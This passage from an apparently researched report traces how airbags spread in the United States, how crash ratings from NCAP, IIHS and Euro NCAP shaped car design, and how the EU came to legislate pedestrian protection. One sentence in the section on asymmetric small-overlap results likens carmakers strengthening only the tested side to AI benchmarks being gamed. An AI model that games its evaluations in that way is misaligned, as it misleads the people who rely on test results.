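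Ford next installed airbags in cars bought by the government. After rescinding the rule, Peck asked the American carmakers to offer airbags voluntarily. General Motors and Chrysler were unenthusiastic, but Ford agreed to supply the government's fleet with 5,000 compact cars with driver airbags in the 1985 model year, and hoped that private fleets would order more.

The three big American carmakers then went from selling a little over 400,000 airbag cars in the 1989 model year to nearly two million in 1990. According to Abeles and colleagues, Chrysler did the most to drive this increase, while Ford followed and General Motors still worried about cost. Iacocca, who had complained to Nixon about airbags nineteen years earlier, was by then the head of Chrysler. Buyers learned from advertising what airbags did, and the reputation Chrysler and Mercedes gained from it helped their marketing as a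 whole.

The timing of the jump suggests that the law caused it, because 1990 was the first year in which every new car needed a passive restraint. But automatic belts also met that requirement, so the choice of airbags was probably a response to buyers. Most Japanese companies had chosen automatic belts, which were cheaper, and only 6 percent of their 1990 cars had airbags, compared with a third of American ones. Two years later the Japanese figure was 54 percent, slightly higher than the American one, although no rule required the switch.

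In December 1991, Congress passed a law requiring driver and passenger airbags in at least 95 percent of each company's cars built from September 1996, and in every car a year later. The deadline for light trucks was September 1998. Abeles and colleagues describe the spread of airbags to all cars as almost a foregone conclusion by the time the law passed, at least for driver airbags. Passenger airbags were rarer then, and the law probably did more to spread them.

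### How well airbags worked

Before 1990, estimates of how well airbags and seat belts worked tended to match the interests of whoever produced them. General Motors had four of its engineers judge 706 fatal crashes, and they concluded that airbags alone would have saved 18 percent of the people who died, and lap and shoulder belts 31 percent. An actuary at Allstate, an insurer that favoured airbags, objected that the sample contained too many severe single-car crashes. NHTSA's 1977 estimates were 40 percent for airbags alone, 66 percent for airbags with lap belts, and 50 to 60 percent for seat belts when worn.

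Researchers at IIHS produced some of the highest estimates. For every 1,000 people in serious frontal crashes, they expected 19.4 deaths with no restraint, 5.4 with lap and shoulder belts and 4.0 with airbags. They based these figures on the small fleet of large General Motors cars, and the difference in injuries between airbags and belts was not statistically significant.

In 1976 the Secretary of Transportation expected passive restraints to save about 12,000 lives a year. By August 2003, airbags had saved 12,776 people in total, according to NHTSA. The forecast assumed an airbag in every car, but even in 2003 only 55 percent of cars and light trucks had them on both sides. It also assumed that few people would wear seat belts, in which case airbags would save more lives. Even allowing for both assumptions, the forecast was probably much too optimistic.

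Early airbags also harmed children and small adults. An airbag that opens quickly enough to catch an adult can violently strike a child leaning against the dashboard. Carmakers had foreseen this danger. In 1969 General Motors reported that an airbag had thrown back a dummy of a six-year-old with lethal force, and the next year Ford warned that a child standing close to the bag might die.

Supporters of airbags took these warnings too lightly. IIHS looked at 4,602 children in cars leaving shopping centres and found only 123 sitting or standing where an opening airbag would hit them early. That is under 3 percent, but across millions of cars it is many children. Suppliers said better folding techniques had solved the problem, and *Passive Restraint Systems* concluded in 1982 that most of the evidence showed no significant danger.

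When passenger airbags spread in the 1990s, they injured and killed some of the people they were supposed to protect. Carmakers, insurers and safety groups worked together to get children into the back seat and develop gentler airbags. The carmakers had been right about this danger, though they had also found it a convenient reason for delay.

### How much can demand explain?

Mannering and Winston credit buyers, who became more willing to pay for airbags as word of real crashes spread. They conclude that the market worked efficiently and see this as a reason to doubt the value of safety regulation. The Japanese companies' switch to airbags supports their view, since automatic belts would have satisfied the law. So does the account of Albaum, who favoured the American rules but says that airbags spread quickly in Canada, Australia and much of Europe because customers asked for them.

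Surveys also suggest that buyers came to care more about safety. In the 1980s, fewer than 10 percent named it the most important feature of a car, compared with about a third from 1996 on. But J. D. Power collected the earlier figures from people who had bought new cars, and a different company ran the later surveys, so some of the rise may come from the change of method.

Law helped create the conditions for this demand, which weakens Mannering and Winston's conclusion. People could hear about airbags saving lives only if some cars already had them. General Motors built its first fleet of airbag cars while a federal deadline was approaching, Ford's compact cars went to the government, and the 1984 rule rewarded companies for choosing airbags. Customers in Europe and Australia could then learn from American experience. If information raised β, much of that information came from the mandate.

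The rule also changed the alternative to an airbag. From 1990 buyers could no longer choose a new car with only ordinary belts, so many were choosing between an airbag and an automatic belt they found awkward. Abeles and colleagues suggest that some may have wanted an airbag mostly to avoid the automatic belt. Buyers may therefore have been willing to pay more for an airbag than they would have in 1975, when they could decline one and still get ordinary belts.

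The law also affected how much airbags cost. In 1981 General Motors said airbags would not sell at $1,100 a car, but that price made sense only for small production runs. Abeles and colleagues found that the cost fell dramatically once production grew. They also found that carmakers tended to overestimate future costs, sometimes deliberately, while the government and campaigners often underestimated them. A carmaker that expected few sales would charge a high price and therefore sell few. A firm legal requirement gave suppliers a reason to invest before demand existed.

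Law was therefore largely responsible for occupant protection at the start, and demand from buyers then took it further than the law required. Without the American rules, airbags would probably still have arrived, but years later and first in expensive cars like Mercedes. Demand explains seat belts less well, because most people didn't wear theirs until something forced them to.

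## How did crash ratings turn occupant protection into a selling point?

In the early 1970s, car buyers had no way to compare how well different models protected them. Federal standards set a minimum, but nobody published how far each model exceeded it. Crash ratings provided that comparison starting in 1979, and carmakers changed their designs to score well. There is less evidence that the ratings changed what people bought.

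### A law mostly about repair bills

The American ratings go back to Congress's *Motor Vehicle Information and Cost Savings Act* (1972), which dealt mainly with money. Congress wanted bumpers that would make slow collisions cheaper to repair, and it set requirements for odometers. But the Act also required the Secretary of Transportation to study how to measure "crashworthiness" and to publish the results "in a simple and readily understandable form", so that people could compare makes and models.

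The Act defined crashworthiness as "the protection that a passenger motor vehicle affords its passengers" against injury or death. A car could therefore be crashworthy even if it was deadly to pedestrians, and official crashworthiness information would cover only the people inside. Streetsblog USA's *Why Regulators Aren't Taming the U.S. Megacar Crisis* describes the legal researcher John Saylor's argument that this wording reinforced NHTSA's view of itself as a protector of consumers. The definition suited a law meant to help people choose a car, and it didn't take away the agency's power to set pedestrian safety standards under the 1966 Act. NHTSA works under an almost identical definition today.

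### From a crash to a number of stars

NHTSA began crash tests for its rating program, NCAP, in 1978 with model-year 1979 cars, according to GAO's *Highway Safety* (1995). The Autopian's *I Bet You Don't Know The What The First Car Crash Tested* dates the first official frontal test to 21 May 1979. Each year NCAP crashed about 30 models head-on into a rigid barrier at 35 mph, while the legal standard used 30 mph. Energy rises with the square of speed, so the rated cars had to absorb 36 percent more of it.

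Two dummies the size of an average man sat in front, wearing seat belts. Instruments measured the forces on their heads, chests and thighs. For the head, NHTSA used the head injury criterion (HIC), which combines how hard the head slows down with how long this lasts:

HIC = (average acceleration)^2.5 × duration.

The head injury criterion (HIC) is calculated from acceleration, in multiples of gravity (g), and duration, in seconds, up to 0.036. An average of 60 g for the full 0.036 seconds gives a HIC of about 1,000, the legal limit. Doubling the duration of a blow doubles the score, but doubling its acceleration multiplies the score by nearly six, so a short, violent blow can score higher than a longer, gentler one. The other limits were 60 g for the chest and 2,250 pounds of force on each thigh bone. NHTSA chose limits that gave roughly a one-in-six chance of a serious injury.

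At first the agency simply published these measurements. Critics said they confused people, and after a Senate committee asked for something better, NHTSA spent 18 months studying what buyers and journalists wanted. Hackney, Kahane and Quarles (1994), in *The New Car Assessment Program*, report that both groups asked for a simpler format. Stars followed in December 1993. To calculate them, NHTSA turned the head and chest scores into probabilities of serious injury:

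P(head) = 1 / (1 + e^(5.02 − 0.00351 × HIC))

P(chest) = 1 / (1 + e^(5.55 − 0.0693 × chest g))

P(either) = P(head) + P(chest) − P(head) × P(chest)

The last line treats the two injuries as independent. The thigh measurement did not count towards the stars.

| Stars | Chance of serious injury |
|---|---|
| 5 | Up to 10% |
| 4 | 10–20% |
| 3 | 20–35% |
| 2 | 35–45% |
| 1 | Above 45% |

A car that only just met the legal limits at 35 mph would have an 18 percent risk for the head and a 20 percent risk for the chest. The combined risk of 34 percent would earn it three stars.

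One crash test cannot place a car very precisely on this scale. When GAO compared NHTSA's results with carmakers' own tests of the same models, only about half the pairs would have received the same number of stars, and 8 percent differed by at least two. NHTSA had also crashed 12 Chevrolet Citations built one after another, and their head injury scores varied widely.

### Did better scores save lives?

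The average risk of serious injury in the American tests fell from over 50 percent for 1980 models to under 20 percent for 1993 models. By then nearly all cars met the legal head and chest limits even at the higher speed. Airbags explain part of this improvement, but death rates suggest cars had become safer before many had airbags.

In *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, Kahane (1994), who worked for NHTSA, compared crash-test scores with deaths in real collisions. Simple death rates can mislead because young men who drive badly may favour certain models. Kahane avoided much of this problem by using 396 fatal head-on collisions in which both drivers wore belts, since it hardly matters which driver was more careless once two cars have met head-on. Kahane then adjusted for the cars' weight and the drivers' age and sex.

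One comparison covered 125 collisions between a car whose chest reading in crash tests was above 56 g and one whose reading was not. In the cars with the higher readings, 80 drivers died, compared with about 68 expected from the cars' weight and the drivers' age and sex. In the other cars, 74 died, compared with about 78 expected. Drivers of the cars with lower readings therefore had a 19 percent lower risk of death. A composite of all the measurements gave a difference of 20 to 25 percent.

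GAO was more sceptical. It divided cars into fifths by test score and found that only the worst fifth had a significantly higher death rate than the rest. Kahane's "poor" group also contained roughly the worst fifth, so the two findings are compatible. A buyer could use the scores to avoid the worst cars, but they were little help in choosing among the others.

Kahane also found that belted drivers' risk of death in head-on collisions fell by 20 percent between the 1979–82 models and the 1983–86 models. It fell by only another 4 percent in the next group of models, a change too small to be statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore came while airbags were still rare and before 1987, when NHTSA's occupant protection standard began requiring cars to pass a crash test with dummies.

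This timing makes the ratings a more plausible cause than law. But carmakers were preparing for the Carter administration's passive restraint rule until 1981, and some of that work may have gone into these models. New designs might also have been safer for other reasons. Kahane did not try to estimate how much of the improvement the ratings caused.

### Harder tests from the insurers

In 1995, IIHS added a different frontal test, in which a car hits a deformable barrier at 40 mph with only 40 percent of its width, on the driver's side. Part of the front has to absorb most of the crash energy, which makes it harder to keep the cabin from collapsing. IIHS rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

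IIHS's *Test performance predicts outcomes in real-world crashes* (2004) reports that in head-on crashes between vehicles of similar type, drivers of cars rated good were about 74 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. Jalopnik's *Here's How IIHS Crash Tests Have Evolved Over Almost 30 Years* reports a much smaller difference, 46 percent, from an IIHS analysis of 14 years of crashes. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) found a clear overall trend toward lower death rates in better-rated cars, though not equally for every group of vehicles. Good ratings in the frontal offset test probably indicate safer cars, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

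Eventually almost every car earned a good rating, so the test no longer helped buyers choose. But people were still dying in these cars, and about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously hurt their drivers involved only a front corner, where the force could miss the car's main front structure. In 2012 IIHS introduced the small overlap test, in which a quarter of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. At first, about 10 percent of vehicles were rated good and 40 percent poor.

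Carmakers responded quickly. By mid-2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. No law required the changes, so this is some of the clearest evidence that a rating can change how cars are built. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports a 12 percent lower risk of death in frontal crashes for drivers of cars rated good than for drivers of those rated poor. The figure covers all frontal crashes because federal data do not identify small overlap crashes, where the benefit is probably larger.

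### Europe and the Rover 100

Before 1997, European law required only a 30 mph frontal crash test, without dummies. A car passed or failed on how far its steering wheel moved, and nobody published the results. Britain's Transport Research Laboratory suggested a public rating scheme, and the country's transport department took up the idea in 1995, according to Euro NCAP's *Creating a market for safety* (2005). The Swedish government and the international motoring federation (FIA) were also early backers of the scheme, which became Euro NCAP.

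Euro NCAP published its first results, for seven small cars, on 4 February 1997. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo earned three stars out of four for occupant protection, four other cars earned two, and the Rover 100 earned one (Global NCAP, *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*, 2017). Five months later the Volvo S40 earned four stars, although carmakers had said that the tests were too severe for any car to do so.

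The Rover's cabin crumpled badly. Euro NCAP (1997) recorded excessive loads on the dummy's head and knees in the frontal test, and on its chest and abdomen in the side test. It also noted that "a little improvement" would have earned the car a second star.

The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017) says that Rover withdrew the car within six months as a direct result, although it could legally have stayed on sale until 2003. The AA, a British motoring organisation, helped found Euro NCAP and so has an interest in the story. Its president recalled that police officers refused to drive the model and that his own wife turned down a childminder who owned one. Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20* says that sales "tanked", and What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* also blames buyers' reaction to the results.

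The Rover 100 was already in trouble, however. Auto Express' *How far has car safety come* says that the car's design dated from the 1980s, and LRO's *Did you know how the Rover 100 was killed off?* says that its sales were already falling behind those of its rivals. Honest John, a motoring site, dates the end of production to December 1997, ten months after the test. The rating probably hastened the car's end. To say by how much, we would need to compare its monthly sales before and after the results with those of similar cars.

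European ratings also correlate with injuries in real crashes. The European Commission says that cars with three or four stars are about 30 percent safer in collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating. One of the studies reviewed in *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers' Injury Severity* found differences between ratings in severe and fatal injuries but not in minor ones.

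Global NCAP's claim that the tests "helped save" more than 78,000 lives should be treated more cautiously, because the figure is an estimate of all car occupant deaths prevented between 1998 and 2015. New European crash standards began to apply in 1998, and the European Transport Safety Council's *Boost the market for safer cars across the EU* credits both these standards and carmakers' efforts to meet demand for safer cars.

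### Why carmakers cared about the scores

Carmakers' behaviour suggests they expected buyers to notice ratings. Renault advertised its star ratings, and in 2001 its Laguna became the first car to earn five stars from Euro NCAP. Fiat's chief executive later credited Euro NCAP with making consumers consider safety. Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* contrasts the belief in 1966 that safety did not sell with a market in which safety "at least in some forms, does sell".

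The law still had some influence. People in the industry told GAO that the American rating test had become the "de facto regulation", because failing to meet the legal limits in a public test could make a car look unsafe. A bad result also typically led NHTSA to check whether the model met the legal standard. A carmaker might therefore improve a car to please buyers, avoid an official investigation or defend itself in court. Mashaw and Harfst add that NHTSA used its ratings to address some matters it could have covered with rules, which was easier than fighting over a new mandate.

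The physical test gave engineers a fixed target. GAO's doubts about repeatability mattered a good deal to a buyer comparing two cars, but less to a company that could run the same crash in its own laboratory and try many designs on a computer. An independent tester made the results believable. Before that, European buyers had only the manufacturers' word about safety, and Ford's 1956 crash brochures were likewise a manufacturer's claims about its own cars.

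Star ratings probably helped buyers more than engineers. Most of the improvement in American test results came before NHTSA introduced them, when it was still publishing raw numbers. Newspapers could already report which cars had exceeded the limits, and perhaps that was enough to prompt the improvement. The stars made the results easier to use in a showroom, but risked making small differences look meaningful.

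Buyers also had a personal reason to use the ratings, because the crash-test dummy sat where they or their family would sit. In the earlier model, ratings raised β, buyers' awareness of what a feature does for them. Euro NCAP published pedestrian scores as well as occupant scores, but the European Commission calls the industry's response to the pedestrian tests "very poor".

### Stronger only where the test hits

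Carmakers can also raise a score without protecting people equally well in untested crashes, and AI benchmarks have the same problem. In *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, Mueller and Nolan (2016) repeated the small overlap test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the results.

| Vehicle | Driver side | Passenger side |
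|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

The RAV4's passenger side caved in up to 13 inches further than its driver side, and its door opened. On the Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. When engineers removed the bumper covers, they could see that both vehicles had different structures on the two sides. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical but also caved in further on the passenger side, perhaps because their makers had used stronger or thicker metal only on the driver side.

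Some of the differences had innocent causes. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals can strengthen the driver's side of any car. The Encore lost marks because the dummy's head slid between two airbags, though the car's structure performed almost identically on both sides. IIHS had also encouraged carmakers to improve the driver's side first if that meant they could do it sooner.

A further check suggests that the tests influenced where carmakers added strength. IIHS ran the older moderate overlap test on the passenger side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the right side of the car, so a model sold worldwide has to pass on both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and at that time it rated only the left side.

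A family member often sat in the neglected front passenger seat. More than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014. Buyers could not see that their cars protected this seat less well, and a good rating gave them no reason to suspect it, so their choices did not mean they cared less about passengers.

IIHS responded by rating the passenger side as well. The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) reports that ten midsize cars earned good ratings, and that the institute's top award would require a good or acceptable result in 2018. By 2023, nearly every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both sides.

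## Why did Europe pass a law to protect pedestrians?

European governments began funding research on pedestrian-friendly cars around 1978, but no law required carmakers to use it until October 2005. In 2001 the carmakers offered to make most of the changes voluntarily. The European Parliament wanted a law anyway, partly because it doubted that anyone could enforce the offer. The law closely followed the carmakers' timetable. In 2009 the EU replaced the law's strictest tests with easier ones and a requirement to fit a braking aid.

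### How a car hits a pedestrian

When an ordinary car hits an adult, the bumper usually strikes the lower leg first. The front edge of the bonnet then catches the upper leg or pelvis, and the body rolls onto the car until the head hits the bonnet or windscreen. A child is shorter, so the head hits further forward on the car.

The European Enhanced Vehicle-safety Committee (EEVC), a research group backed by seven governments, designed four tests for these impacts, using separate body parts instead of a whole dummy. Testers fire a legform, an artificial leg with a knee joint, at the bumper, and an upper legform at the front edge of the bonnet. They also fire a child headform and an adult one at the top of the bonnet. In the strictest version, the legform and headforms travel at 40 km/h (25 mph).

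Sensors in the legform measure how far the knee bends and slides sideways, and how sharply the shin accelerates. For the head, testers calculate the head performance criterion (HPC) like the head injury criterion in American crash tests, but count at most 0.015 seconds of the impact. The usual HPC limit is 1,000.

That limit determines how much room a bonnet needs to bend. In the ideal case, a head arriving at speed *v* slows at a constant rate *a*, so it stops after a time v/a and a distance *d*:

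HPC = (a/g)^2.5 × v/a

d = v² / 2a

At 40 km/h, an HPC of 1,000 allows the head to slow at 92 *g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and this takes 6.8 cm. At 35 km/h, it allows 101 *g*, which takes 4.8 cm. Cutting the test speed by 5 km/h therefore reduces the space needed by 30 percent. Real bonnets need more space because they never slow a head perfectly evenly.

The space is hard to find. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2007) notes that the engine and the tops of the suspension sit close beneath the bonnet, which also needs rigid hinges and a strong lock. Engineers cannot soften the frame around the windscreen, because it protects the occupants if the car rolls over. When the EEVC revised the tests in 1998, it acknowledged that the windscreen and its pillars caused important injuries that the tests did not cover.

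### Two decades of research without a law

In 1985 Britain's Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) built an experimental car with pedestrian protection, based on an existing design. The European Parliament's *Report on the Commission communication ‘Pedestrian protection’* (2002) cites the car as evidence that carmakers needed little more time. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigned for a law, said the pedestrian protection tests had been ready since the early 1990s (ETSC, 2001).

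The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, discussed a draft as early as 1992. One Commissioner promised a proposal in 1997, and another promised one in 2000. By November 2000, Commission departments were considering a draft that would have required new designs to pass all four tests by 2008.

In December 2000 the Commission changed course and gave carmakers six months to reach a negotiated agreement, as Agence Europe's *On Tuesday, Commission organises hearing on "Pedestrian Protection* (2001) reports. It kept preparing a law in case they failed.

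ETSC said the car industry had responded poorly to Euro NCAP's pedestrian tests. It named only one exception, the Honda Civic, which met more than 70 percent of the requirements.

### What the carmakers offered in 2001

The European carmakers' association, ACEA, made its offer in July 2001. Its Japanese counterpart, JAMA, made an identical one within two weeks (*Japanese Auto Industry Commits to Improved Pedestrian Protection with the European Commission*, 2001). Once the Korean association joined, the promises would cover practically every car and small van under 2.5 tonnes sold in the EU. The European Commission's *Pedestrian protection* (2001) sets out the terms.

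| Promise | When | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime running lights | 2002 | Occupants and others |
| No rigid bull bars on new cars | 2002 | People outside |
| Anti-lock brakes on all new cars | 2003 | Occupants and others |
| Two easier pedestrian tests | New designs from July 2005, all new cars by 2012 | People outside |
| The four full tests, or equivalent measures | New designs from 2010, all new cars by the end of 2014 | People outside |

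Most of the early promises required little of the carmakers. Many cars already had anti-lock brakes. Bull bars, the metal frames that some owners fix to the front of a car, would remain on sale as separate accessories. Groups representing pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists opposed the promised daytime running lights because they thought the lights would make their members harder to see.

The changes to the car's front, which did not benefit the buyer, came later. A study due by July 2004 would assess whether the strictest tests were feasible. If they were not, carmakers could substitute measures that protected people equally well.

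Erkki Liikanen, the Commissioner for enterprise, supported the agreement. Agence Europe's *Commission divided on approach to adopt to improve pedestrian safety* (2001) reports that most of his colleagues opposed his approach, some because they thought the industry was offering too little. The British government backed the agreement as the quickest way to get worthwhile protection into new cars, according to Hansard (2001), the record of the British Parliament. The Council, which represents the EU's national governments, backed it unanimously.

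The carmakers' best argument for a voluntary agreement was speed, since legislation could take years. An agreement could also cover brakes, lights and car fronts together. ETSC replied that the agreement looked fast only because it required less. Honda was already selling a car that did better than the first phase would require of all new cars in 2012.

### The argument over lives and costs

*Europe backs 'ambitious' pedestrian protection measures*, a statement from SMMT, the British motor industry's association, said the agreement would achieve 80 percent of a law's aims by 2005. TRL disagreed, and Hansard (2001) records how TRL's estimates changed during that year.

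| Estimate of the first phase | Share of the full tests' benefit: deaths | Share of the full tests' benefit: serious injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 80% for both together | 80% for both together |
| TRL, using similar assumptions | 60% | 70% |
| TRL, using new data from Europe, Japan and the US | about 25% | about 60% |

The industry's single figure made the first phase look better at preventing deaths than it probably was. ETSC expected the full tests to prevent 2,000 deaths and 18,000 serious injuries a year. By TRL's later percentages, the first phase would prevent 500 of those deaths and 10,800 of those serious injuries, or 57 percent of the combined total. Serious injuries make up most of that total, so the combined percentage is much higher than the 25 percent for deaths alone.

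European Voice (2002) reported a dispute over whether to accept an agreement that would save 500 lives a year or pass a law that would save 2,000. Both numbers were probably too high. Two thousand was about 22 percent of the pedestrians and cyclists who died each year, but TRL expected the full tests to prevent only about 10 percent of deaths. In 2007 the Commission put the figure at 626 lives a year. If the first phase offered a quarter of the benefit, it would have saved about 160 lives a year.

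The case for the full tests held even on the lower estimate of lives saved, which was still about four times the figure for the first phase. The Commission later estimated that the full tests would also prevent 32,000 serious injuries, well above ETSC's estimate.

The reported costs were low. European Voice reported that Honda's changes to the Civic cost €10.50 a car, and that ETSC put the average cost of a law at less than €21 a car. Parliament's environment committee put the cost of the full tests at no more than €30. The Commission's 2007 estimate, for somewhat easier tests, was higher, ranging from €27 for a small family car to €85 for a sports car. The cost could rise to as much as €397 if a sports car needed extras such as a pop-up bonnet, which rises to create space above the engine.

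Even at the higher prices, the Commission valued the protection from the revised car fronts, including pop-up bonnets for some models, at 3.4 times what consumers would pay for it. In the earlier model of a purchase, a fully informed buyer would choose that protection if they valued a stranger's safety at 29 percent or more of their own. But carmakers had little reason to think buyers would pay for it.

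### Why Parliament wanted a law

Parliament's committees disagreed about the offer. The legal affairs committee supported it by 13 votes to 12 and the industry committee by 24 to 20, although both attached conditions. The environment committee unanimously urged the Commission to reject it.

Enforcement was a major concern. Parliament's lawyers advised that the agreement was solely between the carmakers, with not even the Commission as a party, and would not be subject to any effective legal control. It contained no penalties, and a new competitor that had not signed could ignore it. Malcolm Harbour, who drafted the legal affairs committee's opinion, replied that the agreement was safe because the EU's approval system would keep cars that failed the tests off the market. But the agreement did not change the approval law.

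Critics also feared that the promise of "equivalent measures" would let carmakers avoid the full tests. The first phase left out the test of the bonnet's front edge, so carmakers could stiffen that edge to support the leg and pass the bumper test. ETSC warned that this could increase injuries to the thigh and pelvis, and that disabling knee injuries could replace repairable shin fractures.

Parliament was also defending its own power. It had recently gained an equal say with the Council over road safety law, and the Commission was proposing to settle an important safety question without a vote on legislation. The transport committee stated in its report that members objected to this procedure as well as to the proposal's content.

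As a compromise, the committee voted 46 to 4 for a framework directive, a law that would set the goals and dates but leave the technical details for later. Thomson, reporting for the trade site Just Auto, writes that Parliament accepted the agreement on the condition that such a law supported it. The Commission proposed one in February 2003. Just Auto said the proposal had ended carmakers' hopes that a voluntary deal would be enough.

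### The law that followed the promise

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2003/102/EC* (2003) took most of its content from the agreement, including the feasibility study. New designs had to pass the first set of tests from October 2005, three months later than the carmakers had offered, and every new car had to pass them from the end of 2012. The second set applied to new designs from September 2010 and to every new car from September 2015, eight months later than the carmakers' final deadline.

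The law did give governments a way to enforce the tests. They would refuse to approve a new design that failed, and eventually prohibit its sale, whether or not the company had signed an agreement. If the study found the second phase unworkable, any replacement had to protect people at least as well. Parliament and the Council would also have to pass a new law before better brakes could replace softer fronts.

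The directive is a useful but incomplete test of voluntary promises. After more than 20 years of little progress by carmakers, the threat of legislation produced an offer within seven months. But the directive passed before the first deadline for redesigned fronts, so nobody knows whether the carmakers would have kept that promise.

The industry's promise on anti-lock brakes is some evidence that voluntary agreements can work. The Commission said in 2007 that these brakes had taken 25 years to reach all cars under 2.5 tonnes, by industry agreement, and that the possibility of legislation might be why they did. Anti-lock brakes also helped the driver and were already spreading, so fitting them to the remaining cars was much easier than redesigning the front of every car to protect pedestrians.

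### Why the EU relaxed the strictest tests

TRL carried out the feasibility study and concluded in 2004 that the second phase was not feasible for every type of car. Studies for the European and Japanese carmakers reached similar conclusions. *A study on the feasibility of measures*, the TRL report by Lawrence, Hardy and colleagues, said that research vehicles appeared able to meet the tests but did not represent the full range of cars on sale.

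ETSC had reason to be sceptical of such claims, because carmakers had called earlier front and side crash standards impossible and then met them within a year of knowing they would become law. But TRL had judged the agreement much less favourably than the industry had, so its verdict carries more weight than the carmakers'. Its verdict was also compatible with some cars passing, because a single standard for every body shape had to allow for the most difficult one.

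The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 78/2009* (2009) replaced the second phase with easier tests.

| Requirement | First phase, 2003 law | Second phase, 2003 law | Replacement, 2009 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the knee may bend | 21° | 15° | 19° |
| Highest shin acceleration | 200 g | 150 g | 170 g, with 250 g allowed in small areas |
| Headform speed | 35 km/h | 40 km/h | 35 km/h |
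| Headform weight | 3.5 kg | 2.5 kg and 4.8 kg | 3.5 kg and 4.5 kg |
| Head limit (HPC) | 1,000 over two-thirds of the area, 2,000 elsewhere | 1,000 everywhere | 1,000 over two-thirds of the area, 1,700 elsewhere |
| Front edge of bonnet | Record the result only | Must pass | Record the result only |

Some of these changes had a scientific basis. A pedestrian's head does not necessarily hit the bonnet at the speed of the car, and researchers from several countries had concluded that 32 km/h was more realistic than 40. The Commission chose 35. It also argued that the bonnet-edge test simulated injuries that rarely happened with modern cars, because a real body rolls over the edge.

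The Commission noted that the new child headform carried more energy despite the lower speed, because it was heavier. The increase is about 7 percent. The adult headform became both lighter and slower, so its energy fell by 28 percent.

The 2009 law required brake assist to make up for the easier tests. This system recognises an emergency stop from how the driver presses the pedal, and helps them brake as hard as the car can. The Commission had considered easing the tests without adding brake assist, but rejected this because the 2003 law did not allow a reduction in protection. Without brake assist, the revised car fronts would have provided only 70 percent of the benefit of the original second phase.

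The Commission expected the new rules, including brake assist, to save 1,128 lives a year, compared with 626 under the original rules. By its valuation, brake assist accounted for about three-fifths of the total benefit to pedestrians and cyclists. Some cars already had brake assist, so these figures overstate the law's effect. If half of new cars already had it and half of those systems met the new standard, the improvement over the original rules would fall from about 80 percent to 50 percent.

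Brake assist also helps a driver avoid hitting a wall or another car. Buyers therefore had their own reasons to want the feature that the EU expected to provide much of the pedestrian protection. They might eventually have bought it without a law, but the Commission thought that only legislation would get it into every car.

The new rules also covered heavier vehicles, which the 2003 law had exempted. Brake assist became compulsory for all new cars in February 2011. The revised tests applied to new designs of lighter cars from February 2013 and to all new lighter cars from February 2018, about 40 years after the research began. The final deadline for cars over 2.5 tonnes was August 2019.

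### Did the law save lives?

The estimates above are forecasts based on old accident records. They are hard to check against actual deaths, because the first phase's effect was probably too small to see in national totals. TRL expected the full tests to prevent about 10 percent of deaths and the first phase a quarter of that, or 2.5 percent. Even that reduction would have come only gradually, as people replaced older cars.

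In a joint letter, ETSC (2025) says that EU vehicle rules contributed to a 36 percent fall in road deaths since 2010, while American road deaths rose by 30 percent and pedestrian deaths by 80 percent. This comparison can't show what softer bonnets achieved, because the European figure includes people inside cars and the two places also differ in their speed limits, streets and vehicles. The Commission had warned that it might not be possible to attribute a fall in deaths to a particular law.

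The directive's timetable allows a better comparison. From October 2005 until the end of 2012, carmakers could sell new designs that had passed the first tests alongside older designs that had not. Both kinds of car used the same roads under the same speed limits. Researchers could therefore compare the severity of pedestrians' injuries in collisions with each kind, adjusting for the pedestrian's age, the local speed limit and the size of the car.

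This comparison would remove most of the effect of safer streets, but the cars could still differ in other ways. Newer models might have better brakes and so hit people more slowly, which would make their bonnets look more protective than they were. Some older designs might already have had fairly soft fronts, which would make the law look less effective. Police records also miss some injuries. Where investigators had reconstructed the speed of each impact, researchers could separate the effect of the bonnet from that of the brakes.

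### From European rules to a trade dispute

While the EU was revising its tests, experts at the United Nations were writing an international version, Global Technical Regulation No. 9, drawing on Japanese, American and European research. It binds carmakers only once a country writes it into national law. Japan had its own pedestrian standard by 2007, with a head test at 32 km/h, and NHTSA's bonnet proposal would align US rules with the global regulation.

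In July 2022 the EU's General Safety Regulation, adopted in 2019, replaced the 2009 pedestrian law. ETSC's *EU-US trade deal* (2025) lists some of its requirements, including automatic emergency braking, lane-keeping assistance and intelligent speed assistance, which helps drivers stay within the speed limit. TRL helped choose the measures. Road Safety Awards' *Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) and the European Commission* gives a forecast of 25,000 lives saved over 16 years by the whole package, not just by pedestrian protection.

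A further set of requirements took effect in July 2026, including pedestrian detection systems in even the cheapest versions of new cars and vans, according to Autonews' Russian report *Поиск пешеходов и слежка за взглядом. В ЕС обновили требования к машинам*. The international tests now also cover the heads of cyclists, who are more likely than pedestrians to hit the windscreen area. ETSC's *Revision of the regulation on protection of pedestrians* (2017) had argued for a compulsory test of the windscreen and its pillars.

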